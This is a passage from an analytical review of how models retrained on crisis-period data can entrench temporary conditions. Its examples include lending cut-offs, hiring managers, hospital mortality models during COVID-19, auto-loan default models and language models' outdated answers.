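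The guarantee also requires that small changes in a model have small effects, which is usually untrue when decisions depend on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice." If doctors treat every patient above a certain predicted risk, a tiny change in a patient's prediction can change whether they are treated, and therefore their outcome. There may be no stable model, in which case retraining never settles. Farina and Perdomo show that an institution can always reach a form of stability by choosing at random among several models. If one of those models would accept a group that had been refused, the random choice also serves as a trial of accepting that group.

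A cut-off can also entrench crisis conditions even when the bank sees the outcome of every loan. Suppose the bank charges a penalty rate to any group with a predicted default rate above 10 percent, and one group defaults at 6 percent on standard terms and 12 percent on penalty terms. Predictions of 6 and 12 percent are both stable, because each leads to the terms that make it accurate. If a crisis pushes the estimate above the cut-off, the penalty rate keeps defaults at 12 percent after the crisis ends. An audit that compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, because the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Trial loans on penalty terms would also show a 12 percent default rate, so the bank would have to offer some of the group standard terms to discover the lower rate.

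In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study models whose decisions can both hide outcomes and change them. They prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead as far from the right model as the parameter range allows, even if the model has no effect on anyone's behavior. Translated into lending, their example is a population in which everyone would repay. The model has a single parameter and can raise one type of applicant's score only by lowering the other's. The lender accepts only the first type, who make up 10 percent of the population and all repay. Retraining then pushes their score as high as it will go and the other 90 percent's score as low as it will go.

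One remedy is to train the model against the worst case within a range of repayment probabilities for refused applicants. In a simulated lending market, this did almost as well as training on every outcome. The range has to contain the true probability, though, and a range based on crisis loans might not.

This theory assumes that nothing but the model changes the world, so a crisis can enter it only as a bad starting point. The evidence for the lending loop in these studies is theoretical or simulated. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, used real credit records but simulated how borrowers responded to the model. The missing outcomes at LendingClub and the risky applicants at Monedo are real, but neither case shows a lender continuing to refuse people who had become good risks.

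### A loop in hiring records

Researchers have observed a similar loop among human managers. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) used a large American retailer's personnel records from 2009 to 2016 to follow 7,615 new hiring managers, who hired 138,323 Black and white workers from company shortlists. They counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or was fired within three months. This happened with 21 percent of Black hires and 19 percent of white hires, so managers had similar experiences with both groups.

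Managers whose first Black hires left early reduced their Black hiring by about 14 percent over the next three rounds of hiring and 5 percent over the three after that, a period of 12 to 15 months in all. Bad first experiences with white workers had no comparable effect. Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences, good and bad together, reduced later Black hiring by 7.3 percent, or about 1,000 hires a year across the company. This combined estimate is imprecise, since nearly 10 percent of their resampled estimates had the opposite sign.

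A manager who avoids a group gets less of the evidence that could correct a bad impression. The effect was larger in areas with smaller Black populations, where managers could probably avoid Black applicants more easily. Managers did not seem to learn from the experiences of others in the same store. In an earlier draft, Benson and Lepage (2021) also reported that managers corrected overly negative beliefs more slowly than overly positive ones, because the negative beliefs reduced hiring.

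Black workers hired after a manager's bad experience were less likely to leave early, which suggests that those managers had begun to demand more of Black applicants. If the managers had instead been prejudiced from the start, and had driven Black workers out and then hired fewer of them, they should have kept having bad experiences.

The managers' reaction faded, probably because most of them kept hiring some Black workers and so kept getting new evidence. The lender's cut-off is stricter and allows no new evidence. Benson and Lepage suggest that hiring algorithms could help by drawing on many managers' experiences, which would indeed make them less sensitive to a few unlucky hires. But a crisis affects many departments at once, so a pooled model with a strict cut-off could make the same mistake throughout the company. No manager would then hire the people whose work could show the mistake.

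### Feedback through opinion

An AI assistant can influence the opinions that its developer later uses to train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population.

In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same quantity. Each user combines noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, while the AI bases its estimate on the users' combined beliefs. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's stated confidence. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate partly reflects their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence more than once.

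The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which measures how much confidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. Beliefs converge to the truth if this product is at most 1. If it is above 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes increasingly certain of whatever its early evidence suggested. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

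The theorem shows that the group will miss the exact truth, but not by how much. It also assumes that the truth never changes, although a group that has stopped responding to new measurements would presumably miss the end of a crisis too. The weights are also assumptions, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and other outside information could weaken the loop.

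They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano, on four topics from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, another copy of the model summarized all the agents' beliefs. The agents were shown this summary as an expert's view and then updated their beliefs. On every topic the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one topic, their average belief rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation supplied no new evidence about the topics and told the agents how much to trust the expert. Because the same model played every part, its biases may also explain some of the convergence.

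Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 real conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of how people used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version, as the hypothesis predicts if newer versions learned from more recent human data.

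However, a new version can change people's behavior for many other reasons, and three dates are a small sample. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't establish lock-in, because it doesn't show that people's beliefs were false, outdated or hard to change.

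Studies from 2026 have observed parts of the loop. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.134 standard deviations. Participants converged by moving away from their initial leanings, whereas the lock-in hypothesis predicts that a chatbot will reinforce what users already believe. The experiment measured only the AI's effect on people. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found influence in both directions in chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the user was the main driver. That loop can operate within conversations, without retraining, and the sample can't show how common it is among other users.

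Other follow-ups are simulations. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), simulated people pass on AI reports that contain no new evidence, and the AI then updates on what they repeat. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates writers and language models learning from each other, and finds that writing stays more varied when each writer's model adapts more to that writer. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalization would prevent lock-in, since it could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But in their model, a loop between one user and one AI locks in only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, so at least one of them must give the other's belief more weight than its own. This is much stricter than the 0.1 that is enough with 100 users.

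Of these studies, only the WildChat analysis looks in real data for the full loop through retraining, and its evidence is indirect. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test the loop with randomized experiments on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could run a similar test with a browser extension that changes the chatbot's answers for some users.

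## Hospital and lending models trained during the pandemic

The most direct way to test for entrenchment is to train the same model with and without data from the crisis, then compare the two versions on data from after it. Andonov and colleagues did this with records from a university hospital in Munich. One of their retrained models performed much worse after the first wave of COVID-19, but the crisis data may not have caused most of the drop.

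### Surgery patients in Munich

The models used information available before an operation to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. The researchers had 107,468 cases from June 2014 to March 2020, 2,251 from the first wave in April and May 2020, and 26,658 from the following 17 months. They used three training windows: the years before the pandemic, those years plus the first wave, and the whole period. For each window, they trained a neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. They held back some records from each window to test the models.

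Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the predictions matters, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change the score.

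| Model and end of training window | Held-out patients from the training window | June–Sept. 2020, after the first wave | Oct. 2020–May 2021, second wave | June–Oct. 2021, after the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, March 2020 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost, May 2020 | 0.923 | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| Neural network, March 2020 | 0.942 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Neural network, May 2020 | 0.877 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.884 |

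In the summer of 2020, the network trained without the first wave ranked about 91 percent of such pairs correctly, while the network trained with it ranked only 75 percent correctly. The difference between the two XGBoost models was much smaller and had almost disappeared by the second wave. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because the new data may reflect temporary changes.

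The first column of results weakens that conclusion. The retrained network was 0.065 behind the original on held-out patients, 98 percent of whom had their operations before the pandemic. The retrained XGBoost model was 0.028 behind the original on held-out patients and 0.024 behind after the wave, so it lost slightly less accuracy than the original. The network trained on the whole period scored only 0.885 on its own held-out patients, which suggests that something other than the first wave made the later networks weaker. The researchers chose new settings for each version of a model, so the versions differ in their settings as well as their training data.

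The networks' difference after the wave was 0.160, which is 0.095 more than the earlier difference of 0.065. Judging by the published confidence intervals, this increase is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

The intervals are wide because few patients died. Sixty-one patients died between June and September 2020, and the retrained network's 95 percent interval runs from 0.61 to 0.89. Its score may be based on even fewer deaths. The study reports that the retrained XGBoost model flagged 46.2 percent of the patients who died in those months. That percentage is impossible with 61 deaths, since 28 would be 45.9 percent and 29 would be 47.5 percent, but it matches 6 out of 13. For both retrained models, other published intervals also fit a group of about 1,300 patients better than the full 6,504. The researchers may therefore have tested the retrained models on only about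 a fifth of the patients they used for the originals.

A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), gives the retraining explanation more support. It depends on the share of flagged patients who die and the share of deaths the model flags. The original XGBoost model scored 0.144 on held-out patients and 0.150 after the first wave, while the retrained one fell from 0.142 to 0.052. The two started out nearly level, so an earlier weakness can't explain the retrained model's drop. But if the 0.052 comes from 13 deaths, the model's predictions for a few patients could have changed it a lot. By the second wave the two models were nearly level again, at 0.177 and 0.174.

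The first wave also seems unlikely to have done so much damage, since it supplied only 2 percent of the records in the second training window and raised the death rate there only from 0.822 to 0.825 percent. It could still have distorted predictions for kinds of patients who were rare before the pandemic. The retrained XGBoost model used 275 inputs, down from 587 in the original, and relied more on age and on how much blood doctors had ordered. The new settings may also explain these changes.

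The Munich results are therefore weak evidence of entrenchment, and any effect was brief. By the summer of 2021 the retrained network was only 0.015 behind the original.

Andonov and colleagues also suggest running the old and updated models side by side for a while after an update, which would reveal a problem whether it came from crisis data or from poor settings. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) advised organizations to retrain on pandemic-era data if their models were failing. Retraining can help while the conditions last, but a side-by-side comparison would help an organization notice when the older model becomes the better one again. According to the same article, American Express instead delayed its new fraud model by nearly a year after pre-launch tests showed that changed shopping habits would set off too many fraud alerts.

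### What the Munich follow-up tested

In a 2024 follow-up at the same hospital, Kagerbauer and colleagues found that models lost accuracy when the pandemic began. Between January to March 2020 and the first wave, the average AUROC of their 269 ordinary models fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the average AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. They also trained 380 models modified to favor recent records or to put all numerical inputs on a common scale, but neither change prevented the loss.

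The study is weaker evidence against discounting old data than it may appear. Kagerbauer and colleagues describe multiplying each record's input values by a factor that rose from nearly 0 on the first day to 1 on the last. A 60-year-old patient treated halfway through the period would enter the training data as if aged 30. This distorts old records without reducing their weight in the average loss.

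With no crisis records in the training data, the study also can't show whether discounting or removing such records would help after a crisis.

### COVID-19 patients in Boston

The Boston-area study, *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, gives clearer evidence that a model can carry one period's death rate into its predictions for the next. Researchers built the model from COVID-19 admissions between March 11 and June 6, 2020, so all of its training data came from a crisis period. They then applied it, with the same coefficients, to admissions from June 7, 2020 to January 22, 2021.

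The share of patients who died fell from 11.1 percent in the first period to 5.8 percent in the second. The model ranked patients by risk almost as well in the second period, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.85 in the first. The researchers flagged patients whose predicted risk would have put them in the top fifth of the original training data. Of the flagged patients, 46 percent died in the first period, but only 22 percent died in the second.

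If only the base rate has changed, a simple formula can correct the predictions. It uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Take a patient with a predicted risk of 30 percent:

1. The patient's old odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429.
2. The base-rate odds were 0.111 / 0.889 = 0.125 and are now 0.058 / 0.942 = 0.062, so the ratio is 0.49.
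3. The new odds are 0.429 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is a risk of about 17 percent.

The formula assumes a pure label shift, but it also works if better treatment has cut every patient's odds of dying by the same proportion. In a logistic regression, the correction lowers the constant term by 0.71 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

For the flagged group, the formula lowers the death rate from 46 percent to 30 percent, still well above the 22 percent who died. However, the study's subgroup results suggest that the starting figure was lower than 46 percent, with about 52 of the 134 flagged patients in the original test group dying, or 39 percent. Applying the formula to that figure, with the whole test group's death rate of 13.3 percent, gives about 20 percent. The base rate therefore explains about two thirds of the fall if 46 percent is right, and all of it if 39 percent is right.

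To make this correction, a hospital has to estimate the new base rate, which takes time. After 300 admissions, a death rate of 5.8 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The corrected risk for the patient in the example could then be from 10 to 24 percent.

The correction also can't help when a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk within a group. Among patients aged 50 to 69, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.70, though this group had only 23 deaths in the first period and 27 in the second.

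The temporary condition was the high death rate among hospital patients in the spring of 2020, and the uncorrected model kept predicting it in the later period. The pandemic itself had not ended, since that period included a second wave.

### Credit scores after emergency aid

Lenders had the opposite problem, because emergency aid made borrowers look unusually safe. Missed payments normally rise with unemployment, but *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) found that they fell in 2020 during a historic rise in unemployment. The Federal Reserve reported that among borrowers with the lowest credit scores, missed payments fell most on mortgages and student loans, where the law required lenders to offer payment pauses.

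The pauses also helped credit scores, because skipped payments didn't count against borrowers. Scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners who paused their mortgage payments and 7 points for other mortgage borrowers, according to a New York Fed analysis described in Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021).

Few people used the pauses, though, so the pauses can't explain most of the overall rise in scores. In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Kowalik, Liu and Wang attribute the rise mainly to people using less of their credit card limits. That was a real improvement in their finances, but it could last only while they kept their balances down.

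*The Role of Credit Scores* tracks people whose scores had recently risen from below 600 to above it. Before the pandemic, their rate of missed credit card payments moved closely with the rate for all borrowers. Afterwards, it rose much further above the general rate. The number of people crossing 600 had also risen after the 2007–09 recession, but it did not then fall sharply as it did after the pandemic surge, perhaps because the earlier gains came from a recovering job market. The essay describes its evidence as suggestive.

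The credit bureau TransUnion similarly found that many people who had moved into a higher score band were missing payments about as often as people in their old band, according to DP Tribune's *Pandemic boost to consumer credit is quickly turning sour for some borrowers*. Some lenders had probably extended them more credit in the meantime. Financial Advisor's *Credit scores got a boost in pandemic but lenders should be wary* reports that many of the people opening new credit lines had seen their scores rise sharply.

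These findings concern a model's inputs, so the problem they describe would affect even a model trained entirely before 2020. Suppose, with invented numbers, that borrowers with a score of 640 used to default 6 percent of the time and those with a score of 590 used to default 10 percent of the time. If a third of the borrowers who now score 640 used to score 590 and still default at 10 percent, the true default rate at 640 is now 7.3 percent. The old model would still predict 6 percent, so leaving 2020 and 2021 out of the training data would not fix the error. The lender would need to know how each borrower's score had changed, and preferably why.

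### Auto loans and unemployment

*Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models* (Fritsch and Prescott, 2026) provides the best evidence that pandemic data changed a lending model. The study used 296,388 American auto loans observed between 2000 and 2025. Every six months, its model estimates the chance that a loan will stay current, fall behind, default, or end for another reason, such as early repayment. The model's inputs describe the borrower, the loan, and the past year's change in unemployment and house prices in the borrower's state.

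Fritsch and Prescott started with data up to 2006, then refitted the model each time another six months of data became available. They kept the method the same and never dropped old data, so any change in the coefficients came from the added months.

In 2006, each percentage point of extra unemployment raised the risk that a current loan would default, relative to staying current, by about 16 percent. After the 2007–09 recession, the figure fell to just under 10 percent. In 2020 it began another sharp fall, to about 3 percent, and it was still that low in 2025. The effect compounds with each point, so the differences become large in a severe recession. If unemployment rose by 10 points, the relative risk of default would be 4.4 times as high under the 2006 estimate, about 2.4 times as high under the estimate from just before the pandemic, and only 1.3 times as high under the latest one.

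At first, the new data improved the forecasts. The model with coefficients from December 2019 overestimated defaults in 2020 and 2021 by about 25 percent, even when Fritsch and Prescott gave it the actual path of unemployment and house prices. Using the coefficients from June 2020 reduced that error by about two thirds, and half of the improvement came from the weaker estimated effect of unemployment. A lender that retrained in the summer of 2020 would have had good reason to be satisfied with the new model through 2021.

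In a later recession without similar aid, a lender using the latest coefficients could greatly underestimate its losses. So could a regulator using such a model for a stress test, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. No such recession has tested the new coefficients, so it isn't certain that they are wrong. Fritsch and Prescott suspect a lasting change, since the unemployment effect also weakened after 2007–09. They think unemployment may be becoming nearly useless for predicting auto loan defaults.

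Fritsch and Prescott checked several other explanations. Loans that never entered a payment pause had almost the same predicted default rates as the full sample, so the pauses don't seem to account for the errors. Changes in the mix of borrowers had only a small effect, and adding interest rates and used-car prices as inputs helped little. The large government payments to households remain a likely cause of the low defaults in 2020 and 2021, but they don't explain why the coefficient stayed low for years afterwards.

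Fritsch and Prescott also added a single dummy variable covering all of 2020 and 2021. With it, the unemployment effect still fell, but more slowly, and ended slightly higher. They take this as a sign that the government's intervention had lasting effects.

This test is less convincing than it looks because a single dummy can absorb the low average default rate in those two years, but not the relationship between unemployment and default within them. If aid kept defaults low even in the states that lost the most jobs, those states would pull the estimated effect of unemployment toward zero. They would also have high leverage because the jump in unemployment was so large. Later years with little change in unemployment would do little to correct the estimate, and the pandemic loans never leave the training window.

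A better test would let the unemployment effect itself differ in 2020 and 2021, or leave those years out. If the effect was still weak in the other years, that would suggest a lasting change. If it returned to nearly 10 percent, the low figure would mostly be a result of the training window.

### Upstart's lending models

Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, described a similar risk in its 2022 annual report to investors (*Form 10-K*). The company warned that most of the models' data came either from years of steady economic growth or from the pandemic, when government aid was unusually large. It had trained the models on more than 44 million repayment events, but almost none came from an ordinary recession. Loans that investors bought from 2021 to mid-2022 earned less than their target returns.

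The report says that the end of the aid raised defaults, which would have happened whatever data the models had learned from. It doesn't establish that training on data from the aid years made the models underestimate borrowers' risk. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) also points to rising interest rates, which made borrowing more expensive. Upstart reported an increase in fraud on its platform in 2021. More generous lending could have raised losses too.

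Paul Gu, Upstart's co-founder, said on the company's *Leaders in Lending* podcast that nearly every type of borrower had gone from doing better than expected in mid-2021 to doing worse than expected in mid-2022. A model trained on unusually good years would produce that pattern, but so would a rise in living costs that hurt everyone. To separate these explanations, Upstart could train the same model with and without the 2020–21 loans and compare the predictions for people who borrowed in 2022. The borrowers and interest rates would be the same for both versions, so any difference would come from the training data.

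Upstart has since changed how its models handle economic conditions. In March 2023 it launched the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how the economy is affecting defaults on its loans (Upstart, 2023). The model takes the calendar date as an input, much as the forecasters used month dummies. Upstart compares the model's predictions for different dates to estimate how much of the default risk comes from the economy and how much from the borrower. It then adjusts its predicted losses to the latest conditions, which affects who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Upstart (2024) also reported that it was retraining its models faster and more often.

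An index of 1 means the economy is having its long-run average effect on defaults. In September 2026 the index was 1.5, so Upstart estimated that economic conditions were raising defaults to 50 percent above that average, years after the pandemic aid had ended. Even a model trained on a typical period would predict too few defaults today, which is another reason to doubt that the aid years alone explain the company's losses.

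Adjusting to the latest conditions can still entrench them for the life of a loan, which is three to seven years for most of Upstart's loans. If the index is 0.75 when the company approves a group of loans, then rises to 1.25 and stays there, defaults will be about 67 percent higher than expected. Upstart acknowledges that it can't accurately forecast the economy, and that defaults usually exceed its original expectations when the index rises.

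A fast response can also cause the opposite mistake. In November 2025, Upstart said it had missed its revenue guidance because its latest model, Model 22, had overreacted to economic signals, according to *Upstart Holdings, Inc.*, a notice to investors from the law firm Kessler Topaz. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that an investor then sued, claiming that the model had approved too few borrowers. These claims are allegations, but an overreaction of this kind would hurt borrowers as well as investors, since people who are wrongly refused loans leave no repayment records that could be used to correct the model.

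## What language models retain from the period of their training text

Upstart's model takes the calendar date as an input, but questions to a language model usually don't include a date. When someone asks what a typical mortgage rate is, for example, the model has been trained on text with different answers from different years.

### How a model answers an undated question

In pretraining, a language model's average loss is lowest when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation followed similar words in the training text. If the text comes from several periods, the model's answer is therefore a mixture of theirs:

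P(a | q) = Σ wₜ Pₜ(a | q), where wₜ = nₜfₜ / Σ nₜfₜ

Here q is the question, a is a possible answer, and Pₜ(a | q) is how often text from period t gives that answer. The weight wₜ depends on nₜ, the amount of text from the period, and fₜ, how often wording similar to the prompt appears in that text. The formula is an approximation, because models generalize from their training text and later training changes the weights.

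Suppose 70 documents give a typical mortgage rate of 3 percent, 30 later ones give 7 percent, and the question fits both groups equally well. The model then gives the 3 percent answer a probability of 70 percent. If the developer has set it to output the most probable answer, it will answer 3 percent every time. If the question instead mentions a recent year and so fits the later documents ten times as well, the probability of the 7 percent answer rises to 300 / (300 + 70), or 81 percent.

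In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found this dependence on the amount of text in a very simple task. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of a past verb ("was") and present or future verbs ("is", "will"). They took the first year for which the present and future verbs were more likely as the model's implied current year. In two OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, this year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 or 2024 after the second. The year implied by counts of the same phrase in each stage's data moved similarly, from 2020 to 2024. Choosing a verb is much easier than answering a question about mortgages, but the result supports the idea that the mix of text sets the weights.

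### Why a crisis can outweigh its length

A crisis can make up a large share of the training text on a subject because people write so much about it. *Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19* (Sosea, Pham and colleagues, 2021) notes that crises produce large amounts of text on social media. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subject gets 100 web pages in an ordinary year and 1,000 in each year of a two-year crisis. Over 15 years of training text, the crisis supplies 2,000 of the 3,300 pages, or 61 percent of the text from 13 percent of the time. With 500 pages in each crisis year, it would supply only 43 percent, and the model would still be more likely to give the answer that holds in ordinary years.

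Text from before the crisis helps here because it becomes correct again when the crisis ends. In the mortgage example, rates rose and stayed up, so the older text only causes errors. A model is therefore most likely to keep describing temporary conditions as current on subjects that people hardly wrote about before the crisis, such as pauses in loan payments or masks for the general public. The wording of the question also matters, since a question that mentions a cough probably matches text from 2020 unusually well.

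### Early measurements

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested whether models predict text from that date best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. The month whose versions a model predicted best was its effective cutoff.

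The training data for the RedPajama model included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in its data were from before 2023, because web crawls pick up many old copies of pages and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. Several other models were trained on a dataset that repeated a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and their effective cutoff was March 2020. Removing the repeats moved the cutoff earlier, as the mixing formula predicts.

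Van Adrichem and colleagues later ran the same test on five models with cutoffs in December 2023. The best matches ranged from September 2018 to November 2020, and four of the five were from before the pandemic. This is evidence against pandemic-era text dominating these models in general. But the test averages over thousands of articles, so such text could still dominate on particular subjects, such as health or travel.

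In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to change the year a model's answers reflect by default. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored a model's answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. Meta's LLaMA 2 70B had a cutoff of September 2022 but scored highest against the answers for 2019. It scored 17.2 out of 100 against the 2022 answers, which rose to 27.4 when the prompt named the year 2022 and included five example questions with 2022 answers.

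Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised the score to 27.9, even though the questions didn't mention a year. Zhao and colleagues had chosen training questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly for 2022, and the model did not improve more on test questions that resembled them. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out newer answers the model had already learned. Fine-tuning on an unrelated set of questions accidentally moved the default year toward 2017, probably because that set relied on information from around then. Human ratings collected in a single period might have a similar effect.

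An earlier experiment separated the effect of the pretraining text's age from that of the fine-tuning data's age. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters each on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on news, Twitter and science tasks, using data from different years, and tested it on data from every year. On average, scores fell by 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test data, and by 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The pretraining effect was small, but fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test did not remove it.

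### Outdated answers in newer models

More recent studies still find outdated answers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and used 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one and two that were simply wrong. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time, the outdated one 15 percent, and one of the wrong ones 3 percent. It therefore chose advice that had once been correct about five times as often as advice that was simply wrong.

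Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text. This fits the mixing formula, because a guideline issued shortly before the cutoff has had little time to accumulate citations.

When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, however, the models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as when asked about the current one, so they didn't simply favor older text. For many of these recommendations, the newer answer had evidently become the default, and the models often failed to give the older one even when the question named an earlier year.

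*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes earlier work that found opposite biases, with some models doing better on older data and others relying too much on recent information. It also describes a test in which eight models often gave outdated answers to medical questions because older literature dominated their training text. Which bias a model shows may depend on how much people wrote before and after the facts changed.

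The date a model gives for an answer does not reliably show whether the answer is current. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on facts from Wikipedia. Their scores fell by an average of 21.7 percent when they also had to date the facts correctly.

### What dates, search and further training can fix

The simplest remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 years, from 1900 to 2250, on a small OLMo 2 model fine-tuned to use such a prompt. When they asked the model for the current year, it gave the one in the prompt 94.6 percent of the time. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt only 1.7 percent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

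The best result for verb tense among the other recent models tested was 53 percent, and larger models weren't consistently better. Most of the years tested are far from the present, so the low figures overstate the practical problem. But even when the prompt gave the year as 2017, the small model's verbs still implied 2020. A model can therefore state the right date while using language that fits a different one.

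A date in the prompt does little to help a model separate training text by period when the text contains no sign of its date. A page telling patients to call before visiting a clinic could be from April 2020 or from last month.

Developers could instead keep the periods separate. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions, leaving out any model whose text ended after the date of the question. This reduced errors caused by using later knowledge by up to 15 percent. But no model is left out for a question asked today, so those trained on text from the pandemic years still influence the answer unless the developer gives them less weight.

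Search tools let a model read current pages before it answers, but they don't always help. Guan and colleagues found that one set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by about 3. In one failure, the search returned the right guideline along with other pages that may have conflicted with it. Newer models may handle such conflicts better. A model also won't search for a current answer unless it recognizes that the question depends on the date, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) cautions that models may miss this when it is only implied.

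A developer can also continue training an existing model on new text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024, using models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on each new month became worse at predicting text from earlier months. Replay, which mixes older text into each update, prevented most of this loss. A model that drew half the text in each update from earlier months did about as well on general web text as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with less than half the computation. Replay improved results on mathematics but worsened them on faster-changing subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch.

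Replay also keeps bringing back text from a crisis. If half of each update is drawn equally from 60 earlier months, and six of those fell during a crisis, then 5 percent of the update comes from the crisis months. Crisis conditions may also persist in a model trained without replay. Li and colleagues found that, even without replay, a model's predictions of Wikipedia facts from a given month could be at their best years after it had trained on that month's crawl. Later crawls apparently still contained the older facts, and people may add more copies by publishing text written with a chatbot's help. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents and filtering the replayed text.

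### Assumptions that nobody looks up

These remedies work best for facts that someone asks about. Suppose a homeowner asks whether to invest $10,000 or use it to pay down a mortgage, when investments return about 5 percent a year. Investing comes out about $200 a year ahead if the mortgage rate is 3 percent, and about $200 behind if it is 7 percent. A model trained mostly on text from years when mortgage rates were 3 percent might recommend investing without mentioning a rate. Since the homeowner didn't ask for the rate, the model may not search for it, and the answer contains no outdated number for the homeowner to notice.

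The tests of outdated facts can't measure this problem because their questions ask for the fact itself. No published study seems to directly test whether language models over-represent pandemic-era conditions or advice.

Sosea and colleagues collected 2,847 tweets about COVID-19, spread evenly from January 2020 to June 2021, and had people label the emotions in them. They trained one version of a language model to recognize those emotions using tweets from the first six months and another using tweets from the last six, then tested both on other tweets from the last six. The early version had an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses, of 0.600, compared with 0.633 for the later version. The gap was largest for anticipation, at 0.485 compared with 0.631, but the early version did better on disgust. Adding unlabeled tweets from the later months to the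 early version's training closed about half of the average gap.

All 18 months were during the pandemic, so the study shows that data from early in a crisis can become outdated before the crisis ends. It can't show whether a model keeps acting on crisis conditions afterwards.

Researchers could test this directly with a comparison like the one in the Munich hospital study, leaving the pandemic years out of one model's training text. They could give both models undated requests for advice where the usual answer changed in 2020 and later changed back. Some of the requests would have to be like the homeowner's, where the outdated condition affects the answer but isn't mentioned in the question.

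## How people's judgments change in a crisis, and whether they change back

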